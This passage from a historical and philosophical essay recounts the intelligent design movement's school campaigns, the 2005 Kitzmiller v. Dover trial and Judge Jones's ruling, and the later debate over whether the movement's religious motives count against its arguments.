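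Ohio was one of these states. In the spring of 2002 its board of education held a debate in a Columbus auditorium between two experts who accepted evolution and two who questioned it (Ratliff, 2004, *The Crusade Against Evolution*, *Wired*). Meyer told the board that it did not need to put intelligent design in the curriculum and should only encourage teachers to cover the disagreements about Darwinism, an approach the institute called "teach the controversy". The board then proposed that pupils learn how scientists "continue to investigate and critically analyze" parts of evolutionary theory. *The American Prospect* objected that the board had not asked for the same analysis of plate tectonics or quantum mechanics, and that the wording would allow teachers to bring up intelligent design. In March 2004 the board approved a lesson plan critical of evolution by 13 votes to 5.

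Some of the movement's leaders had once recommended a different approach. William Dembski, the Center's mathematician, had written in 1996 that they should persuade the intellectual elite and "let the school curricula take care of themselves". But by 1998 the Center had included the ten states in its plan, so anyone who read the leaked document could have expected the school campaign.

By 2005 advocates of intelligent design had received respectful newspaper coverage, cover stories in news magazines and a documentary on public television. Education authorities in Kansas, Ohio, Texas and several other states had taken up the movement's proposals in some form. Philip Gold, a former fellow of the institute, told Seattle Weekly that for its size it was "far and away the most successful campaign of its kind I've ever seen". In August 2005 President George W. Bush spoke in favour of teaching intelligent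 design alongside evolution. The American Prospect's *Inferior Design* (2005) described a "newly rejuvenated war against evolution" that same month.

Dembski responded to the president's remark with an article called "Why President Bush Got It Right about Intelligent Design". Even after the leak, he wrote openly about religion, saying that the theory "destroys the atheistic legacy of Darwinian evolution" and had "incredible traction as a tool for apologetics".

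The movement also had setbacks. In October 1999 Dembski opened a center for the study of design at Baylor University, a Baptist university in Texas. It held a conference that attracted well-known scholars, including the physicist Steven Weinberg. When biologists and other faculty members at Baylor learned about the center, they told the university's president that it would damage their reputation. An outside panel recommended in October 2000 that the center lose its name and move to the philosophy and religion department, and the president quickly agreed. The Kansas board voted 7 to 3 in February 2001 to put evolution back. Internet Infidels' *The Wedge Strategy Three Years Later*, Still's follow-up to his first report, covers both defeats and attributes neither to the leaked document, although Still had more reason than most people to notice if the document had contributed.

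The scientific part of the plan fared worst. In October 2002 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society, resolved that the movement had offered no credible evidence for its claims. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who debated Meyer in Ohio, cited a survey of more than ten million scientific articles from the previous twelve years. Of the 88 references to "intelligent design" it found, most were in engineering journals and none favoured the theory. Meyer answered that Darwinian journals might refuse such articles whatever their quality. He later published an article supporting intelligent design in the *Proceedings of the Biological Society of Washington*. Richard Sternberg, the managing editor who accepted it, was also a research associate at the Smithsonian Institution, and complained that staff there had retaliated against him.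 A federal office found in an initial report that the staff's actions had a "strong religious and political component", according to Education Week's *Federal A Washington Roundup* (2005).

The institute said that it had reached or exceeded many of the Center's five-year targets. NCSE's *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document*, written fifteen years after the leak, concluded that the Center had met essentially none. It counted about 75 items on the Center's list of publications, against a target of a hundred articles, and found no state standards that included intelligent design. NCSE had the advantage of writing after the movement's defeat in court. In 2004 the Center could fairly have said that it had done well on publicity, had made a start with the states, and had produced very little science.

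The leak may still have harmed the movement, which might have grown even faster without it. Meyer complained in 2002 that he was getting many questions about religious motives, and the institute eventually thought the document troublesome enough to deserve a long reply. Nelson said he was certain the controversy would have been much the same if nobody had written or leaked the paper. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right about the period up to 2004.

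### Why a genuine document did so little

Doubts about the document's authenticity cannot explain much of why the leak had so little effect. At first nobody outside the Center could be sure the document was real, so a newspaper editor had good reason to be careful. Forrest argued in 2001 that the Center's activities would prove that a strategy existed even if the document turned out to be a fake. But Ohio approved its lesson plan more than a year after Meyer had told a national magazine that the document came from his offices.

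It mattered more that those who spread the document were already opponents: a secularist website, a few academics, and Forrest, who was active in the New Orleans Secular Humanist Association. The institute mentioned the association three times in its reply. A churchgoing member of the Kansas board had little reason to trust such people about the motives of fellow Christians. Some also exaggerated. One group warned of a plan for religion to control "everyday life, laws, and education". Readers who looked up the document would have found a program of books, conferences and debates, and might easily have decided that the critics were hysterical.

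Many Americans would not have minded the goal anyway. The American Prospect noted that, going by polls, nearly half the country might believe that God made the earth within the last 10,000 years. "So what?" was a good question to put to these people, who would see nothing shameful in a think tank that wanted science to leave more room for God.

Most important, nobody had to make a decision that depended on the document. Critics raised the institute's agenda at board meetings in Kansas, Ohio and Texas, but a board could listen and still vote as it had intended. The institute's moderate requests also made a lawsuit less likely. Meyer had asked Ohio only to let teachers discuss disagreements among scientists, so an opponent would have had little to challenge. Baylor was different because its professors had their own reputations to protect and its president had to answer them.

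If anyone had sued in Skagit County, a judge applying the purpose test would have had to ask why DeHart was teaching from *Pandas*. But the dispute dragged on for two years, and then DeHart quit.

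## How the Dover trial proved a religious purpose, 2004–2005

The Dover Area School District, in York County, Pennsylvania, had about 3,700 pupils, roughly 1,000 of them at its high school. On October 18, 2004, the school board voted 6 to 3 that pupils should learn of "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of other theories, including intelligent design. It made *Of Pandas and People* the reference book.

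A month later the district announced a statement for teachers to read to ninth-grade biology classes. Jones reproduced it at the start of his ruling. The statement said that Pennsylvania required pupils to learn about Darwin's theory and eventually take a test on it, and that the theory was "not a fact" and had gaps. It described intelligent design as a different explanation of the origin of life and referred curious pupils to *Pandas*. It also told pupils to keep an open mind and said the school would leave the origins of life to them and their families.

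The biology teachers refused to read the statement. They told the board in a memo that intelligent design was not science and that presenting *Pandas* as a scientific resource would breach their professional ethics. In January 2005, administrators read it to the classes themselves. They added that there would be no other discussion and teachers would not answer questions. Pupils could leave the room if their parents signed a form. Brian Alters, an expert on science education, testified that this made intelligent design look like a "secret science".

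Eleven parents had already sued, on December 14, 2004. The first listed plaintiff, Tammy Kitzmiller, had two children at the high school and had learned of the dispute from the local newspapers. The ACLU, Americans United for Separation of Church and State, and the Philadelphia law firm Pepper Hamilton helped the parents, according to Education Next's *A Setback in Dover*. The Thomas More Law Center, a Christian public-interest law firm, defended the board. Jones, whom President George W. Bush had nominated, heard the case without a jury from September 26 to November 4, 2005. In their *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2005), the parents' lawyers counted nine expert witnesses, twenty-three other witnesses and many hours of discussion about bacterial flagella.

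### The institute's uneasy part in the case

The Discovery Institute helped the Dover board at first and later criticized it. Before June 2004, Seth Cooper, an attorney at the institute, contacted William Buckingham, who chaired the board's curriculum committee. Two more calls followed. The board claimed attorney–client privilege for these conversations, so the court never heard Cooper's advice. Jones found only that the two men had discussed whether it was legal to teach intelligent design and gaps in Darwin's theory (in the section of his ruling headed *Application of the Lemon Test to the ID Policy*). The institute also sent Buckingham a book, a videotape and a DVD. Dover's science teachers watched the institute's film *Icons of Evolution*, and two institute lawyers briefed the board in a closed session.

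In March 2005 Stephen Meyer told the *Seattle Times* that the Dover board "got it wrong" when it required instruction in intelligent design, because the theory was not yet established enough. This was consistent with his advice to Ohio three years earlier. The policy also invited a lawsuit, which gave him a practical reason to dislike it.

The parents' lawyers stressed the connection, writing in their brief that the board had acted with the help of both the institute and the Thomas More Law Center. The law center probably had more to do with the policy. Its president, Richard Thompson, told Buckingham about *Pandas*, and Jones described the firm as eager to find a test case. The institute never became a party to the suit, but it filed a written argument. Two of its fellows, Michael Behe and the microbiologist Scott Minnich, testified for the board. Behe had also given a talk to Dover residents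 at the board's request, less than a month after Meyer's criticism appeared.

### The drafts of *Pandas*

The parents' lawyers subpoenaed the drafts of *Pandas* from its publisher, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics. The foundation described itself as a Christian organization in its articles of incorporation and tax filings. Its president, Jon Buell, asked Jones in person in July 2005 to let the foundation join the case. Buell then denied that the foundation had the mission stated in its filings, according to *Plaintiffs' Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2005), the account of the evidence that the parents' lawyers asked Jones to adopt.

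Dean Kenyon and Percival Davis, who wrote the book, both acknowledged that they were creationists. Nancy Pearcey, who believed in a young earth, contributed to it. Kenyon and Pearcey were fellows of the Discovery Institute's Center, and Meyer had co-written the book's note to teachers. The Center therefore had much closer ties to the textbook than to the Dover board.

Some drafts of *Of Pandas and People* date from before *Edwards*, the Supreme Court's 1987 decision against creation science, and others from after it. The early drafts defined "creation" to mean that forms of life "began abruptly through an intelligent agency" with their features already intact, such as fish with fins and birds with feathers. The published book gave the same definition for "intelligent design". Between those versions, someone replaced "creationism", "creationist" and similar words with the new term about 150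 times. Jones concluded that this happened in 1987, soon after the ruling.

One draft from that year contains the phrase "cdesign proponentsists". An editor had evidently tried to replace "creationists" with "design proponents" and left the old word's first letter and last four letters in place. The slip later became famous, but Jones did not mention it in his ruling, because the dates and the matching definitions were enough without it.

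The foundation argued that it had expressly rejected creationism by dropping the words "creation" and "creationism". Jones answered that it had changed the words without changing the content. Behe testified that the definition merely described how animals appear in the fossil record. Jones called this illogical because the passage states how life began, which is a conclusion drawn from fossils rather than a description of them. Behe, who had written a section of *Pandas*, also disagreed with some of its language, including its definition of intelligent design, but the board had referred pupils to the book's version of the theory, not his.

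The board's lawyers had a somewhat better argument. They said that "creationism" referred only to beliefs based on Genesis, a young earth and Noah's flood. If so, authors who did not want to defend the flood had an honest reason to choose another word in 1987. Jones replied that this was only one kind of creationism, and he cited a chart that Dover's own curriculum committee had received in June 2004. The chart listed Phillip Johnson, Behe and the intelligent design movement as an example of "progressive creationism", which accepts an old earth. Besides, the Supreme Court in *Edwards* objected to teaching that a supernatural creator made humankind, and that objection still applies to a text that leaves out the flood.

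Jones wrote that the history of *Pandas* was "likely the strongest evidence" that intelligent design was a form of creationism. The parents' lawyers called it the most compelling evidence they had. The evidence was strong because nobody had to guess at a motive. The lawyers had nothing about *Pandas* like Paul Ellwanger's letters, but they could show a court the same definition under two names, one used before a Supreme Court decision and the other after it.

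### The Wedge Document in court

Barbara Forrest testified on October 5, 2005. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2005) records her afternoon session. Eric Rothschild, one of the parents' lawyers, showed passages from the Wedge Document on a screen and had her read them aloud. After she read the two governing goals, he remarked that there was not a lot of science there, and she agreed. She read out the target of ten states with design theory in their science curricula and said that Dover was an example at the local level. She also noted that the Center had planned for legal help in case schools resisted, which suggested to her that it had expected trouble in court.

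Forrest discussed the document alongside other writings by the movement's leaders. In 1999 William Dembski called intelligent design "just the Logos theology of John's Gospel restated in the idiom of information theory". Jonathan Wells had written that he studied for a doctorate in biology so that he could devote his life to destroying Darwinism. The leader of his church, the Reverend Sun Myung Moon, had urged him to do it. In 2004 Paul Nelson admitted in a Christian magazine that the movement did not yet have a general theory of biological design, which he called "a real problem". Seven months later the Dover board mailed every household in the district a newsletter that described intelligent design as a scientific theory that a growing number of credible scientists endorsed.

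Rothschild asked Forrest whether she would object if advocates presented intelligent design only as a religious idea. She said she would "have no problem with that whatsoever". She objected to their presenting it as science, especially in public schools.

Thompson cross-examined Forrest for the board. He asked about her memberships in the ACLU, Americans United and the New Orleans Secular Humanist Association, and got her to say that she did not believe in the supernatural. He suggested that secular humanists were also a movement, with their own publications, educational programs and ideological goals. She answered that they weren't promoting a religious view as science. Jones let Thompson explore her possible bias on questions of church and state but stopped him when he turned to the ACLU's views on obscenity. Thompson had a point about her sympathies, but it helped him little because most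 of what she had read out was by Johnson, Dembski, Nelson and the Center.

Jones called the Wedge Document "dramatic evidence" of the religious nature and aspirations of intelligent design. He treated it as an official statement of the movement's goals, much as Overton had treated the writings of creation-science organizations in the Arkansas case, and found that those goals were cultural and religious, not scientific. The parents' lawyers had said more soberly that it "further established" the point. The document was more quotable than the drafts of *Pandas*, which showed what intelligent design had been before it got its name. But the Center wrote the document eleven years after the changes to *Pandas*, and it showed what the movement's leaders hoped intelligent design would achieve.

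Jones also misquoted the document, writing that the movement's goal was to replace science as currently practiced with "theistic and Christian science". The Center had written of a science "consonant with Christian and theistic convictions", and Forrest read the sentence out correctly in court. The misquotation appears in almost the same sentence in *Plaintiffs' Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, which the parents' lawyers filed four weeks before the ruling, so Jones very probably took it from there. Judges often draw on such filings, but he should have checked this one against the exhibit.

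The two phrases differ somewhat in meaning. A science consonant with Christianity might be one whose results a Christian can accept, as the Discovery Institute had explained in its reply to critics, while "Christian science" sounds like one whose results must fit doctrine. The mistake made the document sound worse than it was, but Jones's conclusion did not depend on it. He quoted the governing goals accurately and gave the correct version of the other sentence in a footnote.

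### Whether the board had to know

The current board members who had voted for the policy had each sworn that they had neither seen nor heard of the Wedge Document before the lawsuit. Thompson's best question to Forrest was whether she had "one shred of evidence" that any of them had, and she said no. The board's lawyers asked Jones to ignore the whole history of intelligent design on the grounds that their clients did not know Johnson or Buell personally, and knew nothing of the Wedge Document or how *Pandas* was drafted.

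This argument is serious because people can't carry out a plan they have never heard of, and several of the Dover officials barely knew what intelligent design was. Jane Cleaver, who voted for the policy, kept calling it "intelligence design" in her testimony. The superintendent understood it only to mean that "evolution has a design". Heather Geesey testified that she did not understand the change she had voted for. She had relied on Buckingham and on Alan Bonsell, the board's president.

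Jones could still use the Wedge Document under the endorsement test, which depends on how a policy looks to an informed observer rather than on what officials meant by it. If a school puts up a religious symbol that the principal takes for an abstract pattern, pupils who recognize the symbol will still think the school favours the religion. By the same reasoning, the nature of intelligent design mattered, and the goals of its developers and promoters were relevant to that. Jones added that Overton had never asked whether Arkansas's education officials had read the creation-science literature he relied on.

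The reasoning works better for the Wedge Document than for the *Pandas* drafts. By Jones's own account, the observer considers publicly available evidence. The Wedge Document had been on the internet for more than five years when the board voted, and Forrest had published a book about it, so an exceptionally well-read resident of Dover might have known it. The drafts were excellent evidence of what intelligent design was, but nobody in Dover could have read them until the parents' lawyers obtained them, so it is a stretch to say that an observer in 2004 would have known about them. Jones did not discuss this problem.

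He also had evidence of what real residents thought. In the ruling's section *Application of the Endorsement Test to the ID Policy*, he considered 225 letters to the editor and 62 editorials about the dispute. The parents' lawyers believed these were everything the two York newspapers had published on it between June 2004 and September 2005. By the parents' count, 146 of the letters and 45 of the editorials discussed the dispute in religious terms. Writers both for and against the policy thought it was about religion.

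The statement to pupils was also evidence of a religious purpose. The district had no similar warning for any other topic in biology or any other subject, and the board had singled out the one theory with a long history of religious opposition. The statement cast doubt on evolution, then offered intelligent design without a warning. Jones found that both a pupil and an adult would see the policy as a strong endorsement of religion.

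### What the board members had said

The purpose test, by contrast, required the parents to show what the board itself wanted, and here Jones relied on events in Dover. He did not mention the Wedge Document in the main text of his account of the board's purpose. The word "wedge" appears there only in the testimony of Joel Leib, a Dover parent, who said the policy had "driven a wedge where there hasn't been a wedge before".

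Bonsell joined the board around the end of 2001. At a retreat in January 2002, the superintendent recorded each member's concerns. Bonsell's first was "creationism" and his second was "school prayer". He raised creationism again at the next year's retreat, where others heard him say that it should share biology classes equally with evolution. That autumn he met the biology teachers, which no board member had done before, to question them about evolution. He worried that if pupils heard one thing at school and another at home, they would conclude that "somebody is lying". After the meeting, one teacher stopped showing videos about evolution, and another stopped having pupils draw a timeline of it in the hallway. This made it hard for the board to claim later that it had wanted to improve science education.

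Buckingham was blunter. The teachers wanted a new edition of *Biology*, a standard textbook by Kenneth Miller, who later became the parents' lead expert witness. At a public meeting on June 7, 2004, Buckingham complained that the book was "laced with Darwinism" and said he wanted one that balanced evolution with creationism. He told reporters afterwards that the country "was founded on Christianity and our students should be taught as such". At the meeting a week later, his wife quoted Genesis and urged people to become born-again Christians, and he and Geesey said "amen". Buckingham then said something to the effect that someone had died on a cross 2,000 years ago, and asked whether someone could take a stand for him.

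In 2002 the district's head of buildings removed a mural about evolution from a classroom and burned it. The head of the science department asked Buckingham about it in June 2004, and according to another teacher he answered, "I gleefully watched it burn." Buckingham demanded that the teachers never allow another such mural, and in return he would support buying their textbook.

The term "intelligent design" came up around the same time. The assistant superintendent testified that, as far as he knew, it was just two words in place of the one Buckingham had been using, "creationism". The board discussed creationism in public over the next few months, but the court saw no evidence that it ever publicly discussed intelligent design. In August the district's lawyer, Stephen Russell, warned the administration by email that the Thomas More Law Center referred to "the creationism issue" as intelligent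 design. He thought the recent talk of putting religion back in the schools would make a lawsuit hard to win, even if reading *Pandas* was voluntary. The superintendent showed the email to Buckingham, Bonsell and another member of the curriculum committee, but they went ahead.

In September the assistant superintendent drafted a milder change that mentioned gaps in Darwin's theory but not intelligent design or *Pandas*. On October 7 the curriculum committee met without the teachers and adopted Bonsell's version within minutes. The full board voted eleven days later, skipping several of its usual steps, partly because two members were about to leave. At the meeting, no supporter of the change explained what intelligent design was or how it would help pupils. Casey and Jeff Brown, a married couple who had voted against the change, resigned that night. Casey Brown said in her resignation speech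 that colleagues had twice asked her in the past year whether she was born again.

The board told the court that it had wanted to improve science education and encourage critical thinking. Jones compared this claim with the board's actions, as Brennan had done with Louisiana's law. The board had consulted no scientists or scientific organizations, and had ignored the science teachers it employed. The only outside advice it took was legal, from the Discovery Institute and the Thomas More Law Center. Jones concluded that the board's stated secular purposes were "a sham".

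Justice Scalia's complaint that courts can't know why a group voted as it did applies less to Dover than to most cases. The board had only nine members, and two of them had led the campaign and stated their reasons at public meetings with reporters present. Other supporters admitted that they had followed those two, although this doesn't establish what Cleaver or Geesey personally wanted.

### The sixty books

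The board deadlocked 4 to 4 in August over buying *Pandas*. In October the district accepted sixty copies as a gift, and nobody told the public who had given them. Larry Snook, a former board member, asked about it at a November meeting and got no answer.

Buckingham had stood up in his church before a Sunday service and asked for donations to buy the book. He collected $850, then wrote a check for that amount to Donald Bonsell, Alan Bonsell's father, with "Of Pandas and People" on it. Alan passed the money to his father, who bought the books. When the head of the science department unpacked them, she found the supplier's catalogue in the shipment, which listed *Pandas* under "Creation Science".

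The parents' lawyers questioned both men under oath on January 3, 2005, to decide whether to seek an emergency order that would stop the district from reading out the statement. They asked repeatedly where the books had come from, but neither man mentioned the church collection or Buckingham's part in it. The facts came out at the trial, where Jones himself asked Bonsell why the money had gone through his father. Bonsell said his father had agreed to take the matter "off the table" because a former board member was complaining about the use of public funds.

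Jones found that Buckingham and Bonsell had both lied. He thought the lies had probably contributed to the parents' decision not to ask for an emergency order, because the parents didn't have all the facts. If so, the lies helped the board for a time, since administrators read the statement to pupils that same month. Some of the board's witnesses also denied what members had said at the June meetings. Two newspaper reporters and some residents and teachers contradicted them, and Jones believed the reporters and residents.

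Jones had plenty of other evidence, but he also took the false testimony about where the books came from as a sign that the board's stated purposes were insincere. He reasoned that people with a genuine secular purpose would have had no need to hide the source. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because people also lie when they are embarrassed or afraid of losing a case.

Buckingham and Bonsell had spoken openly about religion in front of the community whose schools they ran, while the Discovery Institute's fellows left it out when they spoke to school officials. The two men began to deny having done so once they were under oath.

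### What Jones decided

Jones issued his 139-page ruling on December 20, 2005. He held that the Dover policy violated the Establishment Clause because it endorsed religion, the board's purpose was religious, and the policy's main effect was to promote religion. The religious purpose alone was enough to make the policy unconstitutional, so the parents could have won without the Wedge Document, on the evidence of what the board members had said and done in Dover.

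He also ruled that intelligent design is not science, while taking no position on whether it is true. He gave two reasons for deciding the question. He considered it essential to his conclusion, and he hoped to spare other courts a second trial of the same length. He had three grounds, and wrote that any one of them would be sufficient:

- **Supernatural causes.** Science looks for natural explanations that people can test, and intelligent design depends on a designer outside nature. Philosophers have since disputed this ground. Behe conceded that under his own broader definition of science, astrology would count too.
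- **A false choice.** Advocates treated evidence against evolution as evidence for design, as the creation scientists had in Arkansas. But a gap in one theory does not confirm another, and Minnich agreed that irreducible complexity was a test of evolution and not of design.
- **Failed criticisms of evolution.** Scientists had answered the main biological arguments in published research.

The third ground took up much of the trial. Miller answered Behe's argument about the bacterial flagellum by pointing to a simpler structure that some bacteria use to secrete proteins and that resembles part of the flagellum's motor. Behe had also argued that blood clotting needs all of its components, but blood still clots in whales and dolphins, which lack one of them, and in puffer fish, which lack three. In 1996 Behe had written that science would never explain how the immune system evolved. The parents'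 lawyers presented him with fifty-eight articles, nine books and several textbook chapters on the subject, and he said they were not "good enough". He also admitted that no peer-reviewed article supported intelligent design with experiments or calculations that explained in detail how any biological system had come about.

Jones cited the Wedge Document again in this part of the ruling to show that the movement wanted to change the rules of science. The document is fair evidence of that, but it has no bearing on biological questions, such as whether a puffer fish's blood clots. For his findings on the biology, he relied on the expert testimony.

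The judge barred the district from keeping the policy and from requiring teachers to disparage evolution or refer to intelligent design. He also criticized the approach the Discovery Institute had recommended in Ohio, which was to teach the controversy but not intelligent design itself, although Dover had gone well beyond it. He wrote that this approach was a way to avoid scientific scrutiny and was "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard". The institute had not wanted the case, and a federal judge had now written an opinion against both its theory and its fallback position.

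Jones accepted that many of the movement's leaders had "bona fide and deeply held beliefs" and did not accuse them of lying, though he rejected Behe's claim that intelligent design was a purely scientific project for him. He wrote that people should go on studying and debating the idea outside the science classroom. He was much harsher about the board members, who had been proud of their religious convictions in public and then lied about them in court.

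## Does a hidden motive count against an argument? The dispute since 2006

The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of a claim as settling whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but he was right about the ring. After the Dover ruling, defenders of intelligent design accused Jones of committing this fallacy in his treatment of the movement's religious aims, much as the Discovery Institute had accused earlier critics in its "So What?" reply. Several philosophers who did not believe in intelligent design partly agreed with these defenders.

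### The objection

DeWolf, West and Luskin (2007), in *Intelligent Design Will Survive Kitzmiller v. Dover*, argued that religious motives among the movement's leaders would not turn intelligent design from science into religion. They warned that counting such motives would also endanger the teaching of evolution, and cited three of its supporters. Eugenie Scott, who directed NCSE, had signed a humanist manifesto in favour of a philosophy of life without supernaturalism. By their account, the physicist Steven Weinberg had said that a desire to disprove religion motivated his scientific career. Kenneth Miller, the parents' main expert on biology, had written in early editions of a textbook that Darwin knew his theory required a belief in materialism.

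Miller, a Catholic, testified that not everything a scientist writes is a scientific statement. DeWolf and colleagues wanted Jones to apply the same rule to William Dembski. In a single book, Dembski had written that Christ completes every scientific theory and that a scientist can study parts of the world without reference to Christ. Jones quoted only the first remark. All three authors had posts at the Discovery Institute, but by their own reasoning those posts don't count against their argument.

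In *Two Bad Ways to Attack Intelligent Design and Two Good Ones*, Koperski (2008) made the point with the example of one of his professors, a Marxist who had gone into teaching partly to spread his politics. The professor also published in scholarly journals, and Koperski argued that their editors should not consider his politics when judging his papers. Likewise, Trofim Lysenko's theory of inheritance was bad because it failed in experiments, regardless of who in the Soviet Communist Party had promoted it. Koperski, a philosopher of science, thought the intelligent design movement had produced too little science and that its proposals were more radical than the evidence called for. He wanted critics to make these objections instead of talking about the Wedge Document.

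He also quoted Barbara Forrest's 2001 essay, in which she wrote that the movement's members had earned legitimate degrees, "providing them cover" in universities. Forrest overreached here, because someone who earns a doctorate in biology has learned some biology, whatever their reason for enrolling.

Bradley Monton, an atheist who then taught philosophy at the University of Colorado, went further. *Is Intelligent Design Science?* (Monton, 2006) argued that the way to refute intelligent design is to show that the evidence for it is missing. His 2009 book deliberately left out the Wedge Document and considered only the arguments, a few of which he found somewhat plausible. In *How Can an Atheist Defend Intelligent Design?* (2022), Monton paraphrased a colleague's attitude at the time as "How could you give cover to the enemy like this?" Thomas Nagel, another atheist, had complained of much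 the same attitude in *Public Education and Intelligent Design* (2008), where he wrote that people saw sceptics about evolution as "so disreputably motivated" that they denied the sceptics any legitimate interest.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies to Jones less than his critics claimed. None of his three grounds for calling intelligent design unscientific was a motive. He used motive to decide a separate question, whether a government body had promoted religion.

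### Whether a judge should define science

Many of the same people objected to Jones's finding that intelligent design is not science. Plantinga (2006), in *Whether ID [Intelligent Design] Is Science Isn't Semantics*, asked how a judge could hope to settle such a question by declaring an answer, and compared it to legislating the value of pi. Plantinga, a philosopher of religion at Notre Dame, also argued that some claims about a supernatural being can be tested. His example was the claim that God has designed 800-pound rabbits that live in Cleveland, which is easy to test and false. He also pointed out that Newton believed God periodically corrected the motions of the planets, so a definition of science that excludes the supernatural would seem to exclude Newton's work.

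Newton had already come up at the trial. Education Week (2005) reported that a lawyer for the Dover board asked Robert Pennock, a philosopher who testified for the parents, whether Newton's contemporaries had thought he departed from the laws of natural science. Pennock answered that Newton had kept to thoroughly scientific rules for experiment and observation. His position depends on distinguishing ontological naturalism, the belief that nothing exists beyond nature, from methodological naturalism, a working rule under which scientists look only for natural causes, whatever their religious beliefs. Intelligent design breaks the working rule, so in Pennock's view scientists can reject it without prejudice against God.

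This is a good answer to the charge of atheist bias, because a Catholic like Miller can follow the rule as easily as Richard Dawkins can. It doesn't show that science must keep the rule forever. Koperski listed other principles that scientists once treated as fixed and later gave up, such as the requirement that every event have a cause, which Einstein defended unsuccessfully against quantum mechanics. Monton added that scientists permanently committed to natural causes would be looking for the best natural theory, which might not be the true one. But Jones had to decide a case in 2005, and for that it was enough that scientists did work this way.

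Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, had raised a more practical problem in 1982, after the Arkansas trial. Overton had ruled that creation science was not science, partly because nobody could test it. Laudan replied that creationists made plenty of testable claims, such as those about the age of the earth, and that tests had shown them to be false. He thought Overton's account of science was about as far from sound philosophy as creationism is from "respectable geology". Nagel argued similarly about Dover. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Intelligent Design Honesty* quotes him agreeing with the philosopher Philip Kitcher that critics should call such theories bad science or dead science, rather than deny that they are science.

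Laudan's complaint partly fits Jones too. Jones held that science cannot test a supernatural designer, but also that scientists had refuted the movement's criticisms of evolution. These views can be consistent, because the criticisms are separate from the claim that a designer exists. The evidence from whales, for instance, counts against Behe's claim about blood clotting but leaves open whether anyone designed the whale. Still, if scientists had refuted the arguments, that was a simpler reason to keep them out of a biology class than any definition of science.

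Wexler (2006), in *Kitzmiller and the "Is It Science?" Question*, made a legal version of the complaint. He had argued for nearly ten years that teaching intelligent design in public schools would be constitutionally problematic, and he was delighted by the ruling, which he called about 95% correct. But he objected that the Constitution forbids government to promote religion and doesn't address whether schools teach science. A scientific idea can still promote religion. Some studies suggest that people who pray recover faster from illness, but a public school can't lead its pupils in prayer for their health, however good the studies are. And an unscientific idea may be philosophy or ideology unrelated to religion.

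Wexler also worried about how later judges would use Jones's criteria. A worldwide flood is a natural event, so a well-prepared lawyer might argue that "flood geology" qualifies as science and that schools must therefore be free to teach it. He did not object to the scientific evidence itself, because scientists' rejection of intelligent design made it much harder to believe that the board wanted to tell pupils about a real scientific controversy.

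Jones had defenders on this point, including some who disliked the law he was applying. First Things' *Darwin in Dover, PA*, an article in a religious magazine, disagreed with many of the Supreme Court's precedents but held that they obliged him to decide whether intelligent design was religion or science. The Panda's Thumb's *Prof. DeWolf's Critique of Kitzmiller* (2005), on a blog that defends evolution, pointed out that courts classify things all the time, as when an Iowa court had to decide whether a radio was a musical instrument. Wexler would reply that judges normally interpret words in legal texts, and no legal text in the Dover case contained the word "science".

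The Discovery Institute's own lawyers made it harder to avoid the question of whether intelligent design is science. Overton had reasoned that a school may teach a genuine scientific theory even if this incidentally helps a religion. Other courts used the same reasoning to protect the teaching of evolution from people who called it secular humanism. DeWolf and colleagues claimed this protection for intelligent design, saying that its effects on religion were incidental as long as it used the methods of science. They also said that Jones should have declined to rule on whether it was science, but he could not have accepted their defence without deciding that.

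Wexler still seems to be right, since the parents would have won even if Jones had not defined science. He could have limited the expert testimony to the question of whether the board's claim to be improving science education was believable.

DeWolf and colleagues also reported that, by their count, Jones took 5,458 of the 6,004 words in his section on science almost verbatim from the findings that the parents' lawyers had proposed. The origin of the findings cannot show that they are false, but it is a good reason to check them. A reader who checked the passage on the Wedge Document would have found the misquotation about "Christian science".

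### Truth, law and trust

The Dover case combined the questions of whether intelligent design is true, whether the board's policy was lawful, and whether anyone should trust the people who promoted it.

The first question, whether the arguments for intelligent design are true, depends on biology. Jones wrote that they "may be true", and the testimony about flagella, blood clotting and the immune system helped him assess them in a way that their advocates' motives could not. The plaintiffs presented this evidence as well as the Wedge Document, so it is unfair to say that they relied on motive instead of answering the arguments.

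Whether the policy was lawful depended on its purpose, so asking about motive was not a fallacy, just as a jury can ask why a man bought rat poison when it has to decide what he intended. FindLaw's *Why It's Unconstitutional to Teach Intelligent Design in the Public Schools* described the relevant purpose as the one a reasonable person would attribute to lawmakers, given what their law requires. Bowman (2006), in *Seeing Government Purpose Through the Objective Observer's Eyes*, likewise thought that a then-recent Supreme Court decision on government purpose was the best guide to disputes about intelligent design in schools.

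Even DeWolf and colleagues agreed that the board's religious motives were enough to decide the case, but they objected to Jones treating the movement and the board as one. According to their article, Seth Cooper of the Discovery Institute had warned William Buckingham in June 2004 that the board risked legal trouble if it required pupils to learn about creationism. The institute also published a statement on October 6, twelve days before the vote, denying that it endorsed textbook supplements on intelligent design. Cooper gave his account after the ruling, but the published statement supports the distinction between the movement and the board. The Wedge Document is weak evidence of what Buckingham wanted, but Jones used it mainly for the endorsement test.

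DeWolf and colleagues feared that the same rule would let opponents attack evolution by quoting atheists. A school board that voted for evolution lessons to turn children against God would rightly have had a problem under the purpose test. But the private hopes of Weinberg or Dawkins would prove very little about an ordinary board that wanted its pupils to learn biology.

The truth of a theory does not settle whether a policy based on it is lawful. *An Atheist Defends Intelligent-Design Creationism* (2010), Matt Young's Panda's Thumb review of Monton's book, compared intelligent design to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was made of. A school board that put caloric into physics lessons would waste everyone's time without establishing a religion.

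Buckingham and Alan Bonsell gave false testimony about where the sixty copies of *Pandas* came from. A parent who learned this had good reason to distrust whatever else the two men told her about the policy, but their false testimony was not evidence for or against any claim about bacteria.

### When a motive is evidence

How much a motive matters depends mostly on whether the listener can check the argument. Anyone who knows that whales lack one of the clotting factors can see the problem with Behe's claim without knowing his religion. Koperski's Marxist professor was writing for editors and referees who could look up his sources and follow his reasoning. His first-year students were in a weaker position because, if he lectured on the Soviet economy, they knew only the facts he chose to give them. Those facts could all be true and the lecture could still mislead them.

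The pupils at Dover could check almost nothing they were told. Administrators told them that Darwin's theory had gaps and then refused to take questions. A fourteen-year-old had to trust that whoever chose those words meant to teach her biology.

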